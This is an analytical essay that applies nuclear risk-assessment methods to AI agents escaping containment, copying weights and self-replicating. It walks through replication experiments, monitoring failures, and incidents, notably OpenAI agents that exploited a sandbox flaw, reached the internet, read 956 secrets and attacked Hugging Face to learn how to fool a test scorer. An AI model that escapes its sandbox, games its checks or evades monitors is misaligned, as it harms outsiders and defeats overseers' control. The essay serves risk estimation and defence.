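O'Reilly thinks an agent that sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would almost certainly be caught. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and sudden use of processors are warning signs, but say that both are routine at companies that work with AI and that their agents varied how they copied the files. Both sides may be right about different networks. A transfer of 119 gigabytes stands out more at an accountancy firm than at an AI laboratory, but an accountancy firm is less likely to have processors that can run the model. TechRadar's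 *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off that helps defenders, because a worm that spreads faster is easier to notice.

To stop the spread for good, defenders have to lower R as well as clean up machines. Suppose they find 95 of 100 copies, but the weakness that let the copies in remains and R is still 1.5. If the lines descended from the other five are independent, the chance that all of them die out is only 1.3%. Defenders could lower R by, for instance, repairing the weakness or changing default passwords. Bailey thinks the right response looks much like ordinary security, with patches, isolation and good passwords. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on household devices.

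Changing the model is less promising. According to Canal, almost any published method of removing an open-weight model's safeguards works, so a developer can't rely on those safeguards to make later copies refuse.

### Hardware and money

An agent that does not steal computing power has to pay for it. Air and colleagues give rental prices of $5 to $8 an hour for the processors that run Qwen3.5-122B, and $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen models. A month's rental therefore costs $3,600 to $5,760 for the larger model and $720 to $1,440 for a smaller one. A copy that also pays for a successor has to earn twice that until the successor can support itself. The agents in their tests did not have to earn anything, because the researchers provided the servers.

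TechRadar reports that Anthropic suggested a worm could cover its costs by selling its output on a freelancing website. The TV boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day for sale, but only if the model stopped all other work, including searching for new devices.

Stolen devices are free but have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, enough for about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model at 15 devices per copy. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that together these would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre processor. That is about 1/3,300 of an H100 per copy. Such a network could be a nuisance to remove but of little use for tasks that require quick thinking.

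Agents that copy only their text files have a separate end state and avoid most of these costs. *Personality self-replicators* argues that these agents could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses, although they depend more on outside services than viruses do.

### Could the example's 0.25 be defended?

Each test estimates a probability that applies only if certain things are already true.

| Test | Already true at the start | What the result estimates |
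|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | The agent controls a suitable machine | Chance of starting a copy |
| Black and colleagues | Depends on the task | Skill at separate steps |
| Air and colleagues | The agent knows of a weak, undefended server with the right processors | Chance of breaking in and starting a copy |
| Toronto-led worm | The network has common weaknesses, and the worm has tools for copying | Chance of spreading to another machine |
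| Zhou and Freeman | The devices are open, and a large model directs the agent from elsewhere | Chance of installing a small model on all of them |

The example's last branch begins after the weights have reached outside hardware, so using the 81% for it would count the copying twice. The right figure from Air and colleagues is the share of runs that, having transferred the weights, went on to get an answer from the copy. For Opus 4.6 that is 29 of 35, or 83%. For Opus 4 it is 2 of 8, which happens to match the example's 0.25, but eight runs with an outdated model don't justify choosing that number. An agent that had got past the example's other barriers would probably perform more like Opus 4.6, or better.

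If 83% of copies start, 30% of those must last to give the example's branch probability of 0.25. Under the Poisson assumption, this requires an R of about 1.2. At R = 1.5 the branch probability would be 0.48, and at any R below one it would eventually fall to zero. Nobody has measured R precisely enough to choose between these values.

The 0.25 is easier to defend as a statement of uncertainty. An analyst might judge that there is a 38% chance that outside conditions would allow R = 2, which gives a branch probability of 0.66, and a 62% chance that they would keep R below one. The weighted average is 0.25, but no test supports the analyst's 38%.

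There is some reason to assign a lower probability to this stage for a stolen frontier model. Its weights may take up a terabyte or more, while the tests that produced running copies used models of about 120 gigabytes or less. Fewer machines can run the larger model, and their owners have more reason to monitor them. A skilled agent might avoid this problem by switching to a smaller open-weight model, but its survival would then depend little on the stolen weights.

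Overestimating this branch's probability can change the frequency of sustained replication by a larger factor than underestimating it. Because no probability can exceed one, the true value can be at most four times the estimate of 0.25, which would raise the frequency from once in 1,280 years to once in 320. If the true value is 0.01, the frequency falls to once in about 32,000 years.

The existing experiments leave out the search for hardware, the bills and the takedown. A developer could include all three by starting one copy on a large isolated network with few suitable machines, a realistic price for computing time, and staff who remove copies as they would in practice. The number of successors each copy made before removal would give an estimate of R to replace some of the guesswork.

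## Real incidents as partly completed escape sequences

Reactor meltdowns are rare, but operators report many smaller failures that could have led to one. The NRC uses these reports to check its risk models, a method called accident-precursor analysis. An AI developer could do the same with incidents in which an agent completed some of the steps of an escape.

### Scoring an accident that did not happen

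In 1978 the review panel under Harold Lewis recommended analysing real events the way the 1975 reactor study had analysed imagined ones. The NRC set up a programme to do this after the Three Mile Island accident (*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). Analysts map the failures in an event onto the accident sequences in a risk model and calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged (NRC, 1999). They count whatever failed in the event as failed. A barrier that held keeps its usual failure probability, because it might not hold next time.

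An event normally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant scored six in a thousand for cracked nozzles, a degraded reactor vessel head and other defects, although no accident had begun.

In the invented example, an agent's score depends on how far it got.

| Point reached | Chance of the weights leaving | Chance of sustained replication |
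|---|---|---|
| Attempt made | 0.00031 | 0.00008 |
| Sandbox left | 0.0022 | 0.0005 |
| Internet reached | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| Not stopped in time | 0.0199 | 0.0050 |
| Weights copied out | already happened | 0.25 |

An agent that got online and was then halted scores 0.001 rather than zero for sustained replication, because monitoring fails to stop one in five such agents.

The scores let a developer replace the early part of the event tree with a count. The tree predicts that 0.157 agents a year will get online and not be stopped in time. If the developer saw two such agents in one year, the estimated frequency of sustained replication would be 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 a year, or once a century instead of once in 1,280 years. That estimate no longer depends on the first three branch probabilities. The analyst should choose one stage and count every agent that passes it, because scoring each attempt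 by its furthest point and adding up the scores would give almost five times the tree's own frequency.

The NRC also scores weaknesses that nobody has tested, by calculating how much they raised the risk while they lasted. Suppose someone leaves internet access on for a week. At ten attempts a year, the expected number in that week is about 0.19, and the calculated chance of the weights leaving rises by about 0.0007, even if no agent tries anything.

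Weaknesses that overlap in time need special care, and NRC analysts check a plant's other reports for them. If the internet is left on one week and the administrator credential is exposed in a different week, the combined chance that the weights leave is about 0.004. If both mistakes happen in the same week, the chance is about 0.04, because monitoring is the only remaining safeguard.

### OpenAI's agents, stage by stage

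The attack on Hugging Face has an unusually detailed public record. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives times to the minute, so the July agents are fairly easy to place on the tree.

The agents' permitted connection led to a server that supplied software packages. Agents in earlier runs had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet in May, and others had taken administrator control of it in June. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, removed a login that the agents had shared and blocked the flawed paths. On 6 July the rebuilt server rejected three requests for outside addresses. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet again. The July agents had found a different flaw in the same server, so they passed the first two stages less than two days after the repair.

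They then stayed online for more than 11 days before responders began stopping the runs, at 17:37 on 19 July, so they also passed the third stage under any deadline shorter than that. Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. In the fault tree, all of this comes under event M, monitoring fails to stop the agent. The June case is a reason to split M after all, because the tool detected the agents but the response failed to stop them.

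Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, after 17,613 recorded actions by Dubach's count, but the attack had already begun to fade. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not determine why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A developer should not credit a barrier with stopping runs that ended for unknown reasons.

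OpenAI does not mention any copying of model weights but does not explicitly rule it out. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the models involved, and it later moved them to restricted storage.

In the invented laboratory, an agent that was online and had not been stopped would have a probability of 0.0199 of stealing weights and 0.005 of sustained replication. But an analyst must also account for every known failure, and on 19 July agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud storage OpenAI used for them. OpenAI does not say whether any of these opened a store of weights, which would make a large difference to the result in the example.

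| What the agent holds (invented case) | Chance of the weights leaving | Chance of sustained replication |
|---|---|---|
| No credential known | 0.0199 | 0.005 |
| Store credential | 0.109 | 0.027 |
| Administrator credential that also lifts the data limit | 1 | 0.25 |

The agents read the secrets at 14:43, more than two and a half hours after that day's alarm and almost three hours before anyone began stopping the runs. At 1 gigabit a second, a terabyte takes 2.2 hours to copy, so a copy started at 14:43 would have finished less than an hour before the shutdown began. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an agent tried this.

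An agent's aims also affect the score. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and copying their own weights would not have helped with that. A branch probability measured on agents told to steal weights would therefore overstate how close these agents came to escaping, but it might be about right for agents with the same skills and a reason to leave.

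Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, made a more alarming judgement in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating on tests known six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was measuring how much agents' behaviour had changed (how many cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived), not a probability, so her judgement doesn't contradict a score of 0.005. These agents had completed three of the tree's five stages, but the next one, copying the weights, is by far the hardest in the example. Cotra is also worried about a different route, a hidden deployment inside the AI company, which doesn't require copying the weights out of the company.

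### Breaches that began with a live connection

The other cases did not go as far, and most of the agents did not have to break out. The details of the Google, Meta and Australian cases come from Bouke's audit.

| Case (2026) | How the agent got online | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three companies | Outside tester's environment had live internet by mistake | One model stopped after realising its target was unrelated to the task; Anthropic found the cases later |
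| Google's Gemini, three intrusions | Open connection in a test by the same outside firm | The model stopped each time it recognised a real target |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Open connection in a test by the same outside firm | Not reported |
| OpenAI agent, Australian government statistics portal | Open connection from a test environment | Not reported; OpenAI detected it 54 days later |

Bouke counts the Australian case as having an effect outside the agent's limits, but also cites an article in The Record on growing doubts about whether the agent hacked the portal. The public learned of the case 98 days after the event.

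None of these cases is known to have reached weight copying. Bouke also describes no case of weight copying among the 22 incidents in the audit, which ends on 26 September 2026.

The five-stage tree needs a separate branch for an agent that stops by itself, as Gemini did. The third criterion is whether a person or program halted the agent by the deadline. Neither halted Gemini, so a literal reading would put it in the same end state as agents that carried on for days. Counting its stop as a success for monitoring would also be wrong, because the next model might not stop.

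The three cases at the outside firm would probably score very low as precursors to weight theft, because the agents were working from a testing partner's environment, which is a poor starting point for reaching a developer's weight store. Using the example's ordinary value of 0.0199 for them would be a mistake, even though they met the criterion for getting online.

Each incident's score depends on which end state the analyst cares about. The NRC leaves Three Mile Island off its list of significant precursors because the core was damaged. If the unwanted outcome is an agent breaking into somebody else's systems, most of these incidents should be left off too, because the break-in happened.

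### What the 22 incidents have in common

Bouke included an incident only if the developer, the tester or a public body had published its own account. Of the 22 incidents, twelve came from evaluations, six from internal tests and only one from ordinary use. In the other three, agents under training or evaluation reached public services.

In 20 cases, something took effect outside the agent's limits. The other two were experiments designed to make that impossible. Nineteen incidents involved open egress from an environment meant to be isolated. Thirteen agents carried on instead of stopping, while five reports do not mention stopping. Seven incidents involved several agents.

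Some of these counts are more reliable than others. A second reader independently classified the same incidents. The two readers agreed on 86% of incidents about whether agents coordinated and 77% about stopping, but only 55% about whether the task was possible within the rules. Most of those disagreements were over whether the incident report gave enough information to decide.

Bouke also codes the weaknesses that let each action take effect. Sorting the codes so that each incident counts once shows which combinations recur.

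| Weaknesses reported | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Open egress and an exposed or shared credential | 8 |
| Open egress and a public site used as a channel | 5 |
| Open egress and a misconfiguration, no credential | 4 |
| Excessive permissions, no open egress | 3 |
| Open egress alone | 2 |

These are close to cut sets, but not for the example's top event. The credentials in the Hugging Face attack, for instance, belonged to Hugging Face's users and had been exposed on the internet. Internet access and someone else's credential are enough to break into that person's account, but not into the developer's weight store. A fault tree for harm to outsiders would therefore have shorter cut sets than the tree for weight theft, which may help explain why harm to outsiders has happened repeatedly.

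Bouke's "open egress" code also covers both ways of getting online in the example. It applies to both the Hugging Face and Meta cases, although OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the first and Meta's model had a connection that someone had left open in the second. The 19 cases therefore show that the condition "AB or X" keeps occurring, but not how often each half is responsible.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases and found three conditions in all of them: some path to the internet, some safety filters switched off and no real-time monitoring. The last is event M, which belongs to every cut set in the original tree. The example has no event for disabled filters, which are probably best treated as a condition of the whole tree because they can change how often agents try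 to escape as well as what stops them.

### Why unsolved tasks matter so much

Bouke's ratio of 47 between never-solved and solved tasks on the agents' message board comes from two figures that OpenAI published: 198 never-solved tasks out of 898, and their 93% share of the tasks discussed. If D is the number of tasks discussed, then

share of never-solved tasks discussed = 0.93D / 198

share of solved tasks discussed = 0.07D / 700

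ratio = (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

D cancels out, so the ratio does not depend on how many tasks the agents discussed. (Bouke's text misprints 0.07 as 0.97 once, but the final calculation is right.) Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51. Only 198 never-solved tasks exist, so D can be at most about 213, and the agents can have discussed no more than about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

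The ratio compares tasks rather than tries, so it can't serve as a hazard in Bouke's model of competing outcomes. It also doesn't show that failure caused agents to end up on the board. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to end up there, and an agent with an unsolvable task has good reason to use all of that room. Some of the 198 tasks that were never solved may also be very hard rather than impossible.

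Even so, it is a strong reason to give solvable and unsolved tasks separate initiating-event frequencies. If escape attempts were split between the two groups as the discussed tasks were, removing 22% of the tasks would remove 93% of the attempts. This would be easier than most changes to a barrier, but a developer cannot always tell in advance which tasks are impossible, and the hardest solvable tasks are often the most informative.

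### What the incident record leaves out

Reactor analysts start from a much better record, because US plants have to report certain kinds of event. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists all 165 reports for the year, of which 24 remained for analysis after initial screening. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* says the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a core-damage probability above one in a million, and 26 were above one in a thousand.

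For AI there are 22 incidents, but usually no total from which to calculate a rate. IST reports that Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500. Many of the unaffected runs may have had no live connection, so the rate among runs that had one could be higher. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If that means at least 20,000, at most 6% joined the message board.

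Blocked attempts are mostly missing from published incident data, as they are from the data on shared failures. The three requests that OpenAI's rebuilt server refused on 6 July are a rare published example, and a warning that agents were still trying. IST reports that, according to OpenAI, earlier models had encountered the same sandbox weakness and given up. Those encounters would have been useful in a record of precursors, but nobody has published a count of them.

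The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look for them. Most of the events in Bouke's audit date from April to July 2026, and most of the disclosures from July to September. Several companies searched their old records after the Hugging Face attack became public, so the clustering of dates may partly reflect those searches.

Explanations of what caused each incident come largely from the developer, and accounts can differ. OpenAI describes agents that looked for solutions online in order to cheat. METR's investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face for clues about a check on their methods that OpenAI had apparently never switched on. A developer that believed OpenAI's account might hide its answer keys better, but that would have done little to stop agents from seeking clues about the check.

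METR's version also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read the transcripts using AI agents that were often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

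The nuclear programme does not evaluate security-related reports, so it offers no model for scoring an intruder's actions. Its analysts' decades of practice within the programme have been in scoring broken pumps and operator mistakes.

Repairs make old incidents harder to use for estimating current probabilities. OpenAI has removed the package server from its research environment and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If so, the July record overstates the current probability of event M. The agents also change. OpenAI trained the model that led the attack during the weeks when the first message board was open, so the agents that encountered the rebuilt server had already learned to use the old one.

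A developer should therefore score each incident twice. The first score uses the barriers as they were at the time and measures how serious the event was. The second uses the repaired barriers and the current model to estimate how much of that danger remains. It has to include the chance that the repair fails, as OpenAI's did within two days.

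## How uncertain the calculated totals are

The running example's estimate of one sustained replication in 1,280 years comes without a margin of error. Part of the uncertainty is chance, which the event tree already allows for. Even a developer that knew every branch probability could not predict the year in which an agent would get through. The harder problem is that the branch probabilities themselves are uncertain. Paté-Cornell compares the first kind of uncertainty to throwing a fair die and the second to throwing one that may be loaded.

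Current NRC guidance divides this lack of knowledge into uncertainty about a model's inputs, its structure and what it leaves out. The invented fault tree illustrates how much each can matter.

| Change to the example | What is uncertain | Chance of the weights leaving, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.00031 |
| The administrator credential's exposure (K) could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1 | Input | 0.00017 to 0.0017 |
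| That credential also controls the monitor | Structure | 0.00094 |
| One agent in ten is strong | Structure | 0.024 |
| An agent can persuade an employee to copy the weights | Missing sequence | 0.0013 |

The largest change comes from the strong agents. An analyst who varied the seven probabilities but still treated the failures as independent would miss it.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Suppose an analyst multiplies five factors, and each estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 100,000. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 170 either way.

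The 170 comes from working with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A tenfold error is 1 on this scale. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is √5 here, and 10^√5 ≈ 172. If every pair of errors has a correlation r, the general formula is

uncertainty factor = 10^√(5 + 20r)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of about 7,500. (The formula treats "tenfold" as the edge of a 90% range, say, and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.)

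Estimates drawn from the same source share its errors. An analyst who relies on one optimistic benchmark for both the sandbox and the network rules will be too optimistic about both, even if the two barriers fail for unrelated reasons. Reactor analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, covers it in its guidance on meeting the standard for probabilistic risk assessment. A new AI model can make all the old estimates of failure probability too low at once.

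The formula overstates the upper end when probabilities are large, because no probability can exceed 1. In the running example, multiplying all five branch probabilities by ten, and capping them at 1, raises the estimated frequency of sustained replication to about two events a year, roughly 2,500 times the original estimate. Dividing all five by ten divides the original estimate by 100,000.

Wide uncertainty also pushes the mean above the median. With five independent factors, each uncertain tenfold at the 90% level and small enough to avoid the cap, the mean is about 130 times the median. A developer's median estimate could therefore fall within a limit on the average yearly frequency while its mean estimate far exceeds that limit.

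### A one-in-eight chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left, an unwanted event in the middle and an event tree on the right. The fault tree has six threats: recursive self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals), resistance to correction, sabotage of the off switch, and malicious use by people.

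Each threat has a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 and must get past two or three barriers, each of which fails with a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. For recursive self-improvement, the central values are 0.15 for the threat, 0.6 for failure of the sandbox, 0.4 for failure of limits on computing power and model size, and 0.45 for failure of alignment techniques. Multiplying them gives 0.0162. The preprint adds the results for the six threats.

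The preprint accounts for uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every input from its range and recalculates the total. A thousand runs gave a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is remarkably narrow for the probability that an unprecedented event will happen at some point in a period of more than four decades.

The preprint's own sensitivity test gives a wider range, from 8.2% when all six threats are set to the low ends of their ranges to 17.9% when all six are set to the high ends. That is wider than a 90% interval, so the last two rows of this table add a fairer comparison and an outer limit, both recalculated from the preprint's list of inputs.

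| How the inputs vary | Chance of losing control by 2070 |
|---|---|
| All 23 inputs drawn separately (published 90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| All six threats at their lowest or highest values (published) | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| All 23 inputs at their 5th or 95th percentiles together | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| All 23 inputs at their lowest or highest values together | 4.3% to 30% |

The published interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws each input independently. A single path is uncertain by about a third either way, but when the simulation adds six independent paths, a high draw in one usually offsets a low draw in another, so the published interval extends only about 12% either side of the median. Running the simulation a million times would estimate the ends of the interval more precisely but would not widen it.

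Independent draws are hard to justify here. The threat estimates come largely from the same few reports and surveys, so if those sources overestimate the threat from power-seeking, they probably overestimate the threat from deceptive alignment too. The 17 barrier entries also cover only 11 different barriers. Alignment techniques appear in three paths, and separate draws can give them a 35% failure rate in one path and 55% in another during the same run.

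Each barrier's range is also narrow, extending exactly 0.1 either side of its central value. According to the preprint, many of these values have no direct source. The sandbox's range of 0.5 to 0.7 is based partly on informal experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a human guard into letting it out. Those experiments provide little evidence about a software sandbox.

The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently. With the same central values, the total could be as high as 38% if the barriers on each path fail together as often as their individual rates allow. It could be zero if the barriers on each path never all fail together. Tucker, Ginzburg and Oberkampf review ways to calculate such bounds when an analyst doesn't know how the inputs depend on one another.

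The preprint discloses most of these problems. It lists independent barriers and mutually exclusive threats as assumptions, calls its estimates subjective and highly uncertain, and warns that it may underestimate correlated failures. It also attributes the narrow interval to consistency within the model. But it treats that consistency as a sign of robustness, and it presents agreement with expert estimates as support, although its inputs came from several of those estimates.

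The other half of the bowtie contains a plainer mistake. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if humans lose control, and concludes that efforts to limit the damage would mostly work. But under its formula, the 1.85 has already been multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by 12.8% gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six outcomes that can occur together. The 1.85 is therefore no reason to expect limited damage after a loss of control.

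### The margin of error in the 1975 reactor study

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found similar false precision in the *Reactor Safety Study*. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, they judged the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, too small, but could not say what the right factor was.

Their most damaging example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which shut down a reactor. The 1975 team put the chance that one rod fails at 10⁻⁴. If the three fail independently, all of them fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred disables all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team did not know which was closer to the truth, so it took the geometric mean:

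√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure used instead "boggles the mind". They recommended giving bounds instead of a single number when data are scarce, and carrying those bounds through the rest of the calculation.

Critics of a reactor safety study objected that it examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. An AI developer would make the same mistake by applying one laboratory's branch probabilities to another without adding uncertainty.

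Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement. They pointed out that racetrack odds are only opinions, yet match the results well over many races. They were more worried about judgements of events nobody had experience with, and several of the preprint's inputs are judgements of this kind.

The study's defenders disputed the direction of the error more than its size. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were 13 times too small. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk.

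After the review, the NRC told its staff that they could use the method to rank accident sequences and compare designs. They were not to use it for absolute failure probabilities without adequate data, or to make the 1975 estimates the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who requested the study would also receive the review. The NRC substantially changed the first version of its successor study, which covered five plants, and two groups of outside reviewers examined the second version.

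### Sequences nobody listed

Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. An analyst can try to show that the omissions are small. Lewis and colleagues counted a missing sequence as significant if it would at least double the total risk, and they knew of none found since 1975. Some of them still had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up.

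Their argument for optimism relied on experience. Power reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt, and the study's estimate was within a factor of 100 of the highest rate consistent with that record. If the study had overlooked a type of accident, precursors of it might therefore have begun to appear, but the only possible example was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, was not persuaded and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

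His objection is stronger for AI, where the experience is shorter and the agents keep changing. Suppose the invented developer has closed every route on its fault tree and wants to show that unlisted routes will release the weights no more than 0.0001 times a year. At ten attempts a year, the chance of release per attempt must be at most 0.00001. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 attempts without a release, all by comparable agents against the same barriers.

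The NRC suggests handling incompleteness partly through monitoring, feedback and corrective action, and allows a deliberately pessimistic estimate for a known gap. A developer could do both by adding an event called "unlisted route" to the tree and raising its probability each time an incident reveals a route the analysts had missed. That probability would still be a guess, but leaving the event out is equivalent to setting its probability to zero.

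### What a wrong number can and cannot be used for

An overconfident total can do harm because people repeat the number without its caveats. The NRC's press release for the 1975 study said that people living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Lewis and colleagues found that people had misused the executive summary, the most widely read part of the study, in arguments about nuclear safety. People could easily repeat "one in eight by 2070" without its caveats too.

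The uncertainty remains even if no one calculates a total. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted that the uncertainties in a probabilistic risk assessment come from incomplete knowledge of plants, people and accidents, not from the method. Someone who calls a risk "low" has the same gaps in knowledge but gives others less to check. Paté-Cornell writes that verbal assessments generally ignore dependence between events, and that anyone who decides to disregard a rare disaster should at least do so explicitly.

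The bowtie preprint's sensitivity test ranks alignment techniques as the most influential group of barriers, with an effect of about 10.5% either way. The test did not cover limits on computing power and model size, but the preprint publishes its inputs, so a reader can calculate that these limits would have an effect of about 11.5%. A government that relied only on the preprint's conclusion might have funded the wrong barriers.

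Errors in uncertain inputs generally matter less when comparing two designs that share those inputs. In the running example, a hardware limit on outgoing data leaves about one-ninth as much risk as halving the monitor's failures, and that ratio stays the same even if the estimated chance of getting online is ten times too low. An error in the model's structure is more dangerous because it can reverse the advice, as the link between the administrator credential and the monitor did.

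Analysts can look for shortcuts without using probabilities. The 1975 study found that a check valve problem made the largest contribution to core melts in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. The finding was useful even though nobody could say how likely a meltdown was.

Errors matter most when an estimate is compared with an absolute limit, unless the estimate is very far from that limit. The preprint compares its 12.8% with a threshold of one in a million, and even the 4.3% from its most optimistic inputs is 43,000 times higher. The invented developer's estimate of 0.00078 sustained replications a year is just inside its limit of 0.001, so if any branch probability were underestimated by 30%, the true rate would exceed the limit. If the total were uncertain by a factor of 170, the developer would need an estimate of about one in 170,000 years to be confident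 of meeting the limit. Better estimates alone are unlikely to be enough, so the developer would probably do better to add a barrier, such as the hardware limit, that it can test without predicting what an agent will do.
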